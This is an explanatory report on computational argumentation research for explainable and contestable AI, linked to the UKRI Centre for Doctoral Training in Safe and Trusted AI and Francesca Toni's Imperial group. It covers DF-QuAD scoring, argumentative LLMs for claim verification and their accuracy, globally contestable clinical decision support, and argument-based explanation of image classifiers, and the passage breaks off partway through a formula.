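# Explainability and argumentation research at the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI

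## The centre, and how a graph of arguments is scored

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence is a four-year PhD programme in London. King's College London leads it in collaboration with Imperial College London, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body, pays for it under grant EP/S023356/1. Its students study how to assure people about what AI systems do and why. Some of them use computational argumentation, many working with the Imperial computer scientist Francesca Toni. This branch of AI represents information as arguments that attack or support one another, and uses formal rules to decide which prevail. It can lay out the reasons for and against an automated decision as a graph. A person can read the graph, dispute a reason and see whether the decision changes.

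### The centre and Toni's group

King's College London (2019) announced in *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* that the centre would take five yearly cohorts, about 65 students in total, starting that September. The centre welcomed its fifth cohort, of 20 students, in October 2023 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023). Recruitment since then has been for "aligned" students, who take part in the training but bring their funding from elsewhere. The centre's *Apply Now* page advertised at least four such places for 2024, and a later version advertised one for 2025.

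The centre is still running. Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a register of UK research infrastructure, listed it as active in October 2026, and the students who entered in 2023 would normally finish in 2027. *STaR-AI*, a newer doctoral programme at King's College London, builds on the centre's work, but its supervisors all come from King's.

The centre specialises in symbolic AI, in which a system's knowledge takes the form of explicit statements or rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. According to the centre's home page, *Training the next generation of experts*, researchers can verify explicit models and draw from them explanations that people understand. The same page calls a system trustworthy if the average user can have "well-placed confidence" in it. That standard is demanding because a fluent explanation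 can make users more confident in a system than they should be. It is harder to meet for the neural networks in wide use, because researchers have to build the explicit model themselves and then show that it matches the original network.

Much of the argumentation work comes from Toni's group at Imperial, the Computational Logic and Argumentation Group, which also has other funding. Imperial College London's *Projects* page lists two large awards to Toni for argumentation-based explanation. One is a European Research Council grant for ADIX (Argumentation-based Deep Interactive Explanations), from October 2021 to September 2026, and the other is a research chair from J.P. Morgan and the Royal Academy of Engineering, from October 2020 to September 2025. A paper by the group on that subject is therefore not necessarily a product of the centre.

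Two papers show how hard it can be to assign credit. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges the European grant, the chair, an Imperial fellowship and two doctoral training centres, including this one. At least two of its thirteen authors, Gabriel Freedman and Fabrizio Russo, were students of the centre, yet the centre's *Publications* list, which covers work by its students, omits the paper. The list does include *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024). The first is best described as a paper by Toni's group that the centre helped to fund, and the second as student work from the centre, written with that group.

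### Scoring an argument graph

An argument graph starts from a claim in dispute. Other arguments attack or support the claim, and further arguments may attack or support those. Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which ignores its attackers and supporters. A formula then uses the base scores and the attack and support links to calculate each argument's strength, also between 0 and 1.

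The papers call such a graph a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF ("bipolar" because it has both attack and support). Freedman and colleagues write it as ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩. A is the set of arguments, R⁻ the set of attack links, R⁺ the set of support links, and τ the function that gives each argument its base score. No link can be both an attack and a support. They also restrict the graph to a tree, in which each argument has exactly one path to the claim and no path loops back on itself. This makes the calculation simple, because it can start with the outermost arguments, whose strength is their base score, and work inwards.

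Most of these papers use a formula called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It has two steps. The first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, and all its supporters into another. For attackers with strengths v₁ to vₙ, the combined attack is

a = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

and the same expression over the supporters gives the combined support, s. If there are no attackers, a is 0, and likewise for s. Each extra attacker closes part of the remaining distance to 1, so attacks accumulate without the total ever exceeding 1.

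The second step moves the argument away from its base score, v₀, by an amount that depends on the difference between a and s:

- if a = s, the strength is v₀;
- if a > s, the strength is v₀ − v₀ × (a − s);
- if s > a, the strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (s − a).

The stronger side moves the argument's score towards 0 or 1 by a fraction of the remaining distance equal to its lead over the other side.

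Take a claim with a base score of 0.5, one supporter at 0.85 and one attacker at 0.70. Support leads by 0.15, and the distance from 0.5 up to 1 is 0.5, so the strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. Now add a second attacker at 0.5. The combined attack becomes 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, which exactly matches the support, and the claim returns to 0.5. (Freedman and colleagues use the same 0.85 and 0.70 in an illustration, about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, but report a strength of 0.75. DF-QuAD gives that figure only if the claim starts at about 0.71.)

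An argument can also attack the reasons for or against a claim. Suppose an argument with strength 0.4 replaces the second attacker and attacks the first attacker instead of the claim. The first attacker's strength falls from 0.70 to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42, support now leads by 0.43, and the claim rises to 0.715. The new argument has no direct link to the claim, but it counts in the claim's favour because two attacks lie on the path between them. In general, an even number of attacks on the path makes an argument a "pro" and an odd number makes it a "con".

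DF-QuAD is deterministic, so the same graph always gives the same strengths. Anyone can redo the calculation by hand, which helps when someone wants to know why a score came out as it did. The score can still be wrong, because the base scores come from a person, a trained classifier or a language model, and the formula passes on any error in them. The formula also doesn't account for overlap between arguments, so whoever builds the graph has to catch duplicates. If the second attacker in the example were only a rewording of the first, also at 0.70, the combined attack would be 0.91 and the claim would drop to 0.47, although nobody had offered a new reason.

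### What a challenge requires

Finding the weak point in a graph is of limited use if the system behind it cannot change. Leofante and colleagues call a system contestable if people can challenge its decisions on stated grounds and the system can change in response. They note that explainable AI researchers typically aim to expose faulty behaviour and leave its correction to others, without requiring that the system can change.

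The motive is partly legal. The paper cites Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the European data protection regulation, which protects a right to contest certain automated decisions. In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force from 5 February 2026. Article 22C applies when an organisation uses personal data to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects and no human is meaningfully involved. The organisation must inform the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. This right is narrower than a right to contest the model, because it covers only decisions about that person, and the Article does not require any particular technical form of explanation.

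Leofante and colleagues break contestability into five components. The system being challenged needs a model, which turns inputs into outputs, an explanation method, and a method of redress, the change a system makes after a successful challenge. The challenger needs a way to produce grounds for the challenge, such as evidence that the system did not take into account. The fifth component is interaction, a means for the two sides to exchange explanations and grounds, such as ordinary conversation or a formal protocol between machines. The challenger may itself be a machine, a possibility that Leofante and colleagues found earlier researchers had generally ignored.

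Their main example is a bank that decides on loans with three rules:

1. If an applicant is employed and has had no career breaks, the applicant counts as continuously employed.
2. If the applicant is continuously employed, grant the loan.
3. If the applicant is not continuously employed, refuse it.

The first rule does not cover an applicant who has a job but has taken career breaks, so the bank treats them as lacking continuous employment and refuses the loan under the third rule. One could object to this on several grounds.

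The applicant can challenge the output, in this case the refusal. They can do so without an explanation, but an explanation helps them make a better objection. If they learn that the career breaks were decisive, they can produce evidence that their employer encouraged them to take the breaks for training.

An applicant can go further and challenge the reasoning. Suppose the breaks were parental leave. An applicant who sees how the first and third rules applied to them can object that the bank is treating parental leave as a gap in employment, and that this is biased against people who take it. To make this objection, they need an explanation that shows the steps between input and output.

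Finally, someone can challenge the whole model. A bank manager or a regulator might read the first rule with no particular applicant in mind and conclude that its definition of continuous employment is too strict. They need a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour on all inputs.

### Why a list of features gives too little to challenge

Many common explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, produce a list of input features with a number for how much each contributed to the output. For the refused applicant, the list would show career breaks counting heavily against the loan. The applicant could reply that the breaks were for parental leave, but not that the bank has defined continuous employment badly. Continuous employment is a concept the model forms from its inputs, so it does not appear in the list.

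More accurate numbers would not close the gap. Suppose a second bank refuses anyone who is out of work or has had a career break, and has no concept of continuous employment. It would reach the same decision as the first bank on every application. A method that looks only at inputs and outputs cannot tell the two apart, even though the first bank needs to repair a definition and the second needs to reconsider a blanket exclusion.

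Leofante and colleagues also criticise counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to be different for them to get another result ("without the career breaks, the bank would have approved the loan"). They say these explanations don't allow for the possibility that the decision was wrong, and that each comes as a single statement, so people can't ask follow-up questions.

Feature lists can still help someone challenge an output, and the authors are more hopeful about existing technical explanations than some other researchers, who want explanations to cover the rationale for developing and deploying a system. But showing the intermediate steps is not enough either, because an explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the output. An explanation based on the loan rules is faithful because the rules are the model. With a neural network,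 someone could present steps that the network never followed, and the applicant would contest the wrong thing. The authors also ask for robustness, since two applicants with nearly identical circumstances might otherwise receive quite different explanations.

### Redress, and the case for argumentation

If the parental-leave objection succeeds, the bank could make a local correction, granting this loan without changing the rules. Or it could make a global correction, changing the shared reasoning and so later decisions too. The paper suggests a global correction that adds an exception to the first rule for breaks due to training or parental leave.

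Redress is harder for a model with no written rules. The authors cite FIND, a 2020 tool for text classifiers from Toni and colleagues, as one precedent. It shows users a word cloud for each of a set of neurons in the network. Users switch off the neurons that seem to respond to the wrong words, and further training adjusts the model to do without them. ADIX has been moving towards a more cautious design. The project's progress report to September 2024, CORDIS's *Argumentation-based Deep Interactive EXplanations (ADIX)*, describes placing corrections in a "wrapper" around the model and leaving the model itself unchanged, partly because user feedback may itself contain biases and errors. The researchers were still working on these methods at that date.

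The five components do not specify what makes a challenge successful. Some person or procedure has to judge the grounds for it, otherwise every complaint would change the system. One possible procedure is to add the objection to an argument graph as a new argument, recalculate the scores, and see whether the decision still stands.

In the loan case, the claim "refuse this loan" might have a base score of 0.5 and one supporter, "the applicant lacks continuous employment", at 0.8. The claim's strength is then 0.9. If the applicant attacks the supporter with "the breaks were parental leave", at 0.9, the supporter falls to 0.08 and the claim to 0.54. However strong the objection, attacking the supporter cannot bring the claim below 0.5, because removing the reasons for a claim only returns it to its base score. To lower it further, the applicant needs an argument against the refusal itself. The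 base score in effect sets the burden of proof, so a bank that set it at 0.7 would make refusal the default before considering any arguments. Any serious right to challenge a decision would have to include the right to challenge the base scores.

Leofante and colleagues go further and call computational argumentation "ideally and uniquely suited" to contestability. They support this claim by surveying separate lines of work. Argument graphs can approximate other models, including neural networks and random forests, or serve as the model directly. Established methods for revising and repairing a body of arguments could provide redress. Argumentative exchanges provide a form of interaction. In these dialogues, parties who disagree take turns revealing arguments to settle the disagreement, and both the challenger's view and the system's are represented.

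The survey makes a reasonable case that argumentation is well suited to supporting contestability. "Uniquely" seems too strong, since the survey also allows that other techniques, such as formal verification and logic-based explanation, could support some aspects of it. The survey is a position paper with no experiments. It acknowledges that combining the pieces into a complete contestable system would take considerable engineering work, including software able to handle very large argument graphs. One of the partial examples it cites is an early version of Freedman and colleagues' argumentative LLMs, in which a language model writes the arguments and a formula such as DF-QuAD computes the verdict.

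## Making a language model's decision open to correction

A user who thinks a large language model (LLM) has made a mistake can say so in the chat, but nothing guarantees that the model will change its answer, or that any change will be for the reason given. Freedman and colleagues designed argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs, to make corrections more dependable. An LLM writes and scores the arguments, DF-QuAD calculates the verdict from them, and users can then edit the arguments and scores. Freedman worked on the method as a doctoral student at the centre, and the centre's grant partly funded the work.

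### From a claim to a verdict

ArgLLMs carry out claim verification, which means deciding whether a statement is true or false. They do it in three steps:

1. The LLM writes a short argument supporting the claim and another attacking it, though it can decline if it finds no convincing argument. A graph of depth 1 stops there. For depth 2, the LLM also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
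2. The LLM gives each argument a confidence score from 0% to 100%, based on whether the argument is correct and how well it supports or attacks its target. This becomes the base score. The claim gets either a neutral base score of 0.5 or an estimated one, for which the LLM states its confidence that the claim is true.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength. If it is above 0.5 the verdict is "true", and otherwise "false".

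With a neutral base score, the arguments alone decide the verdict, whereas with an estimated score, the model's prior opinion also strongly influences it. If the LLM gives the claim a base score of 0.9, attack must exceed support by about 0.44 before the verdict changes to "false".

### How accurate the verdicts are

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, each half true and half false. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim contains claims that need several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. They compared ArgLLMs with three simpler ways of using the same models. They asked the model whether the claim was true (direct questioning), asked it for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and counted anything above 50 as "true" (stated confidence), or asked it to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought).

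Seven models took all three tests, and GPT-4o took MedClaim only. These results show the range (both ArgLLM columns are for depth 1):

| Model and claims | Direct question | Stated confidence | Chain-of-thought | ArgLLM, neutral claim score | ArgLLM, estimated claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5, MedClaim | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
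| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The authors conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain-of-thought. That is fair for the versions with an estimated claim score, but the arguments seem to contribute little to their performance. The prompt that produces the claim's base score is nearly identical to the stated-confidence prompt, so comparing the results of these versions with those for stated confidence gives a rough measure of what the arguments add. Across all 22 combinations of model and dataset, the difference at depth 1 is never more than 0.04 in either direction, and it averages less than half a percentage point in favour of the arguments. GPT-3.5's loss on MedClaim comes from asking for a number instead of an answer, since its stated confidence is no better than its ArgLLM. GPT-4o's fall to 0.74 with a neutral claim score also suggests that much of the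 performance comes from the model's own confidence.

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and outside tests on later ones are less favourable. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, used the same three sets of claims to test a rival method, in which an LLM judge compares supporters with attackers in pairs. With Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tried, ArgLLMs scored about 68% on every set, while direct questioning scored 76% on MedClaim and about 81% on the other two. The rival method also did worse than direct questioning with this model. The claim in the paper's worked example starts at 0.5, which suggests that the team tested the weaker, neutral version of ArgLLMs, so the results may somewhat understate how well ArgLLMs can perform.

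Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested ArgLLMs on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode off. The task was to judge the outcomes of debates and discussions from six collections, such as which side had won. ArgLLMs were right about 65% of the time, compared with 74% when the model was asked directly. Freedman and colleagues had a different task in mind for ArgLLMs, and Han and colleagues' own argument-based method did better on this one. It reached 78% by generating arguments from each speaker's point of view and taking the starting score from a separate decision model, although that decision model scored 77% without any arguments.

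On this evidence, ArgLLMs do not make a capable model more accurate and may lower its accuracy by about ten points. The case for them therefore depends on what users gain from being able to correct them.

### What a correction is guaranteed to do

Freedman and colleagues prove that ArgLLMs using DF-QuAD have two properties, for graphs of any depth and width:

- Base score contestability: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
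- Argument relation contestability: adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

The proof follows the effect of a change along the path to the claim. When an argument gets stronger, whatever it supports gets stronger or stays the same, and whatever it attacks gets weaker or stays the same. Each attack on the path therefore reverses the direction of the change. A pro argument has an even number of attacks on its path, so the reversals cancel out. The graph is a tree, so no other path can have a conflicting effect. Adding an argument is equivalent to raising its base score from 0, at which it has no influence.

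The paper gives an example from StrategyClaim in which Mixtral wrongly judged a claim false. A user sees that the attacking argument rests on a fallacy and cuts its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the verdict to "true". If the claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument with a score of 0.7, the attacking argument initially scores 0.2 higher than the supporting one, so the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. After the correction, the supporting argument scores 0.2 higher, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

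But both properties allow a correction to have no effect. Suppose the claim has another attacker, with a strength of 1. The combined attack is then 1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 1) = 1. It is still 1 after the user cuts the fallacious argument's strength from 0.9 to 0.5, so the claim stays at 0.35. Even refuting the fallacious argument completely would change nothing, because the other attacker already brings DF-QuAD's combined attack to its maximum.

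Freedman and colleagues also define strict versions, in which a correction must change the claim's strength. DF-QuAD does not satisfy them, but they show that another formula, the quadratic energy model, does. It adds the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers, so the other attackers still count when one is very strong. A base score of exactly 0 or 1 can still block a change. In the same example, the correction raises the claim's strength from about 0.20 to 0.30. The verdict is still "false", since even the strict versions require only a change in the right direction. In their tests, the quadratic energy model was slightly less accurate than DF-QuAD.

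Both formulas respond to bad corrections as reliably as to good ones. If a user lowers the score of a sound argument, the claim's score moves towards the wrong answer.

### How far the graph explains the verdict

Freedman and colleagues call the graph a faithful explanation because a fixed calculation produces the verdict from its arguments and scores. They contrast this with chain-of-thought, where the steps a model writes down may have little to do with how it reached its answer. This advantage applies only to the final step, from the graph to the verdict.

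The graph is faithful to the calculation, but it does not show why the LLM wrote those arguments or scored them as it did. In the StrategyClaim example, users can see that Mixtral gave a fallacious argument a score of 0.9, but not why. Mixtral may in effect have already settled on "false" and scored the arguments to match, and the graph would look the same whether or not it had.

An estimated score for the claim makes this worse, because it can decide the verdict and the model gives no reasons for it. If support and attack are equal, the verdict is the model's prior opinion. With a neutral score, the arguments fully account for the verdict, but GPT-4o's accuracy on MedClaim was nine points lower than with an estimated score.

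A person contesting a single verdict can remove a bad argument without knowing where it came from, but a developer who wants the model to stop producing such arguments needs information that the graph doesn't contain.

### Improving the scores and the arguments

Toni's group has followed up the method in several directions, and Freedman co-authored the two papers on scores and on combining models. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) looked for a better source of base scores than the LLM's stated confidence. They tried three methods that generate ten samples for each input and measure how much the samples agree. They tested 36 configurations, combining three models, three datasets and four versions of ArgLLMs. Asking the model directly, which takes much less computation, gave the best accuracy in 25 configurations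 and was not significantly worse than the best in the other 11.

This shows only that stated confidence beat these alternatives, not that it is a good measure of an argument's quality. The models were small, each experiment ran once, and the team had to rescale the other methods' outputs to fit between 0 and 1, which probably disadvantaged those methods.

A single model may also miss arguments that another would produce. Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, had three small open models write arguments about the same claim, merged the arguments into one graph, and used a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, to score them. With a neutral score for the claim itself, the best accuracy was 0.715 on TruthfulClaim, 0.695 on StrategyClaim and 0.580 on MedClaim. When GPT-4o mini scored the claim as well, accuracy rose by about 13 points on average, to as much as 0.837, 0.804 and 0.733. GPT-4o mini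 alone reached 0.802, 0.794 and 0.760, so the combination was more accurate on the first two datasets but less accurate on MedClaim, perhaps because the small models have less medical knowledge.

Ng and colleagues also tried merging arguments with similar meanings, which should stop DF-QuAD from counting the same reason twice. This lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, so duplicates do not seem to have been a major source of error.

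*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a web application. Users can move a slider to change an argument's base score, add supporters and attackers, or upload documents for the LLM to draw on. They can also object in ordinary language, and the application turns the objection into an argument. The application limits graphs to depth 2 to avoid overloading users, although the paper reports no user study. The example shown is the forecast "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030". Forecasting suits the method because nobody can look up the answer, so readers have only the reasons to go on. Deniz Gorur, Antonio Rago and Toni have built a separate forecasting system in which several agents, running on different LLMs, find sources and extract arguments from them.

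In all of this work, the user decides what to change and then sees the result. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) instead start from the result a user wants and search for changes that would produce it. Each link in their graphs has a weight between 0 and 1, which controls how much of an argument's strength passes along it. The algorithm changes each weight slightly, measures the effect on the claim's strength, and then adjusts all the weights to bring that strength closer to the target. It repeats this until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. The researchers tested the algorithm on randomly generated graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, setting each target halfway between the lowest and highest strengths that the graph allowed. It always succeeded, usually in a fraction of a second.

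Yin and colleagues prove that changes to the weights can produce any strength between those two limits, but the limits can be close together. In the paper's example, a user wants to lower a film's score from 0.827 to 0.3. The figures given for that graph imply that no choice of weights would bring it below about 0.77, so the user would have to change a base score or add an argument. Working backwards from the wanted answer is also risky, because the algorithm may find weights that nobody has a reason to adopt. The algorithm could help a developer find which links matter most, but a person contesting a decision would still have to justify the changes to the weights.

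### Corrections that carry over to later cases

An ArgLLM writes new arguments for every claim, so correcting one graph does not correct the next. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with ArgEval, a system that allows global correction. Toni's group did this work with a clinical researcher at Imperial, and the centre is not among its funders.

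Before any case arrives, ArgEval uses an LLM to list the possible decisions from policy documents and write a general graph of arguments for each one. Each argument has a condition for when it applies. For instance, one argument against brain surgery applies if the tumour involves critical areas of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of daily functioning. When a case arrives, an LLM extracts the relevant facts from the description. The software then deletes the arguments whose conditions are not met and computes a score for each decision with DF-QuAD. All cases share the general graphs, so changing an argument in one affects every later case in which that argument applies.

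Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They drew on four clinical guidelines and narrowed the options to nine treatments. They used 360 synthetic patients, one for every combination of four ages, three results for a tumour marker, five levels of daily functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. Rules reviewed by an oncologist labelled each treatment for each patient as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended". The main measure was the share of the 3,240 labels that agreed with ArgEval's scores. This measure was lenient because a score of 0.6 counted as agreeing with both "recommended" and "maybe recommended".

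Agreement varied widely across the eight versions of ArgEval, from 0.44 to 0.85 with gpt-oss-20b and from 0.63 to 0.88 with Qwen3-30B. Asking the same models directly gave 0.88 and 0.86 respectively. Versions in which the LLM estimated a base score for the treatment did particularly badly. The authors suggest that a treatment with a high score in general may still be wrong for a particular patient. The paper also adapted ArgLLMs to the task. They scored slightly lower than direct questioning on agreement but ranked the treatments better. ArgEval needed far less computation than either because it generates its arguments only once.

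For the correction experiment, the researchers deliberately chose a version with middling results, at 0.80. For one patient, it had ranked two unsuitable options, surgery and high-dose radiotherapy, above a suitable chemotherapy drug. The radiotherapy graph already contained the right objection, that older patients usually do better on a lower dose, but the supporting arguments outweighed it. The researchers raised the base scores of the attacking arguments a little and lowered those of the supporting ones until the radiotherapy option's score fell just below 0.5.

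The errors about surgery needed a different correction. The graph had the right arguments against operating, but the LLM had failed to infer that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The researchers reworded the descriptions of two of the facts the LLM was supposed to extract. With both corrections, agreement over the full set rose from 0.80 to 0.88, or by about 250 labels.

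This is good evidence that a correction prompted by one case can improve results in many others, an ability ArgLLMs lack. It is weaker evidence that the system would improve in use. The researchers made the corrections themselves, with the reference labels available, and measured the gain on the same 360 patients instead of a new set. A third of those patients had tumours in the thalamus, so a correction for one was bound to affect many. The corrected system also only matched direct questioning of the same model, scoring 0.8784 against 0.8775, a difference of about three labels.

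The guarantees that Freedman and colleagues proved also do not cover the surgery repair. They apply to changes to scores and arguments, whereas rewording a description changes an instruction to an LLM, and only testing can show whether the LLM will respond as intended. Such testing is more important when corrections are global, because a mistaken change would also affect later patients.

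## Explaining and correcting image classifiers, causal models and biased decisions

Unlike language models, image classifiers and credit-scoring networks cannot write their arguments in words, so researchers who want to argue about their decisions must first choose what counts as an argument. Students at the centre have tried visual features, learned rules, causal links and the recorded facts about a person.

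Some of their methods explain a model after it has been trained, so researchers have to test whether the explanation is faithful. Others build rules or corrections into the model, which guarantees faithfulness only for the part they control.

### Explanation as an exchange of arguments

The first of these projects builds on argumentative exchanges, which Rago, Li and Toni defined in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023). ADIX and Toni's research chair, not the centre, funded that work. Two parties, such as a machine and a person, each have a private argument graph about the same claim. A party's stance is positive if the claim's strength is above 0.5 and negative if it is below. When the stances differ, the parties take turns adding attacks and supports to a shared graph. Each party must accept the other's links but chooses its own base score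 for any argument that is new to it. The exchange ends when the stances agree or nobody has anything to add.

Suppose a machine is assessing the claim that a film is worth watching, with a starting score of 0.7. The argument "the acting is poor" (0.8) counts against the claim, and "reviewers complained about the lead" (0.6) backs up that argument. "The plot is good" (0.4) counts in the claim's favour. DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.336. The scores come from a worked example in the paper, which labels the arguments only with letters; the film details are invented.

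The person gives the claim an initial strength of 0.6. They know the points about the acting (0.8) and the plot (0.2), but not the one about the reviewers. They also know that the lead won a prize for the role (0.6), which attacks the point about the acting, and that the story comes from an acclaimed novel (0.5), which supports the point about the plot. The claim's final strength for them is 0.712.

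1. The machine presents the poor acting and the person presents the good plot. Each already had the other's argument, so no score changes.
2. The machine adds the reviewers' complaints. The person gives them a base score of only 0.2, and their strength for the claim falls to 0.648. At a base score of 1 it would have fallen to 0.432, and the exchange would have ended with both parties against the film.
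3. The person replies. If they mention the prize, and the machine also scores it at 0.6, the machine's strength for the claim rises to 0.42 and the disagreement remains. If they mention the novel, and the machine scores it at 0.5, the strength rises to 0.546 and the exchange ends with both in favour.

The prize is the stronger argument on its own, but it only lowers the machine's score for the poor acting from 0.92 to 0.80, while the novel raises the machine's score for the plot from 0.4 to 0.7. An explainer that always presents its strongest argument can therefore leave out the one that would settle the matter.

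Rago and colleagues tested several strategies on randomly generated graphs, with 1,000 simulated exchanges for each set-up and no human participants. A machine that listed up to four reasons to a silent simulated human resolved 8.6% of disagreements. Taking turns raised this to 18.8%, but the gain was not significant when the machine could present only three arguments, so some of it came from presenting more arguments. When the machine also gave every new argument a base score of 1, 55.5% of disagreements were resolved. The simulated human moved to the machine's original stance in only about a fifth of those cases. In most of the others, the machine changed its own answer, and the simulation does not show whether it was right to do so.

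### Debates about images

*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) uses exchanges of arguments to explain trained neural networks. The centre funded Kori's work on the paper. Each argument is a visual feature, a pattern that the network detects in part of an image.

The method first learns a list of typical features for each class, called a codebook, and replaces each feature of an image with the nearest entry. It also trains a second classifier, a surrogate, to reproduce the original network's answers from these entries. Two agents, both small neural networks, then debate each image. One presents features for the class the original network chose, and the other for the runner-up. An agent that receives a feature treats it as a support if it raises the agent's confidence in the chosen class, and as an attack if it lowers that confidence. The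 exchange is "free" because the same feature can be a support for one agent and an attack for the other, which Rago and colleagues did not allow. The debate stops when the agents agree or when new features add little.

A person sees two rows of highlighted image regions, one for each agent. Every feature bears directly on the classification, so there are no replies to replies as in the film example. The features are unnamed, but the paper suggests that experts could name them. There is nothing to correct, because the debate does not change the network.

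The tests compared the debate method with four others that score parts of the image (Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and LIME), using images of animal and human faces and two standard network designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. One measure, completeness, is how often the surrogate matches the network's answer when given only the features from the debate. For a properly trained DenseNet, completeness was 0.99 on animals and 0.96 on humans, compared with 0.70 and 0.74 for the best rival methods.

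This is good evidence that the debated features are enough to recover the answer, but not that the network relied on them. Other figures in the paper give some reason to doubt that it did. The properly trained DenseNet classified 96% of the animal faces correctly, while the surrogate classified only 78% correctly from the full set of features, so the two must have disagreed on at least 18% of the images. In another test, the researchers trained the network on human faces after switching 10% of the labels. The network was then right 61% of the time and the surrogate 91%. If both figures were measured against the same labels, the surrogate disagreed with the network it was meant to explain on at least 30% of the images.

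Most debates about the properly trained DenseNet also ended without agreement, with the agents agreeing on 24% of the animal faces and 42% of the human ones. Kori and colleagues trained the agents to disagree, and interpret more agreement as a sign that features of one class have leaked into another's codebook. Agreement did rise after the label switching, to 44% and 54%. Kori and colleagues also suggest that agents agree less about uncertain models, which they represented with untrained networks. That pattern is less clear, since the agents agreed more about untrained networks than properly trained ones in two of the four comparisons.

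### Rules with exceptions

The surrogate is the weak point of this method, and one way to avoid it is to classify images with the arguments themselves. Jacob, Kori and colleagues (2025) built such a classifier in *Object-Centric Neuro-Argumentative Learning*. Jacob was an Imperial undergraduate, and Kori co-supervised Jacob's MEng project, *Neuro-Argumentative Machine Learning with Images* (2024).

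The classifier uses assumption-based argumentation, in which an argument is a chain of rules that may rest on assumptions. Each assumption has a contrary, and one argument attacks another by establishing the contrary of an assumption that the other needs. A small example has two rules:

- An image belongs to class 1 if it contains a circle and is normal.
- An image is abnormal if it contains a square.

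"The image is normal" is an assumption, and "the image is abnormal" is its contrary. An image with only a circle belongs to class 1, because nothing attacks the assumption. If the image also contains a square, the second rule establishes the contrary and defeats the argument for class 1.

The system looks for a stable set of arguments and does not score them. In a stable set, no argument attacks another, and every argument outside the set is attacked by at least one inside it. There can be several stable sets, and the classifier assigns an image to a class only if that conclusion appears in all of them.

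A neural network divides the image into objects and predicts the properties of each, such as its shape, colour and size. The software records these as facts. A learning program then takes ten images that belong to the class and ten that do not, and searches for rules and exceptions that separate the two groups.

On simple drawings that the researchers generated from six known rules, the system's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was between 96 and 99 out of 100 on four classes. The system scored lower on the two classes that depend on position, with 75 on "a red circle above a blue square" and 84 on "a red triangle to the left of a green circle". On CLEVR-Hans3, a harder set of computer-generated 3D scenes in three classes, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 65% for a plain ResNet and 85% for NS-CL, which also identifies objects but classifies them with a neural network.

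Some of the errors are easy to diagnose because people can read the rules. For "contains a blue square", the system learned "contains a square that is neither red nor green". The two are equivalent only because the drawings have three colours, so a yellow square would count as blue. One of the CLEVR classes requires a large cube and a large cylinder, but the learned rule requires only a cube that is not small. Anyone who knows the class can see that the rule omits the cylinder, which is why the system wrongly accepts many images from another class. They could presumably add the missing condition by hand, although Jacob and colleagues did not test such repairs.

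The rules cover only the step from facts to class, so they cannot explain why the neural network labelled an object blue, and a wrong label leads to a wrong class even if the rules are good. Training the network also requires lists of the objects in each image and their properties, which few collections of real photographs have. The rule search slowed considerably as the researchers added examples, it can end without finding any rules, and its results varied in quality.

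### Editing a network's causal links

The method in Russo and Toni's *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks* (2023) lets people correct a network directly by disputing causal links, which are drawn as arrows from one feature of the data to another. It does not use an argument graph. Russo did this work as a doctoral student at the centre. Leofante and colleagues cite the method as one of the few computational forms of contestability that already existed.

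The method extends CASTLE, an earlier technique that trains a network to predict the target and also each input feature from the others. The weight of the link from feature i to feature k is

wᵢₖ = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₕ²)

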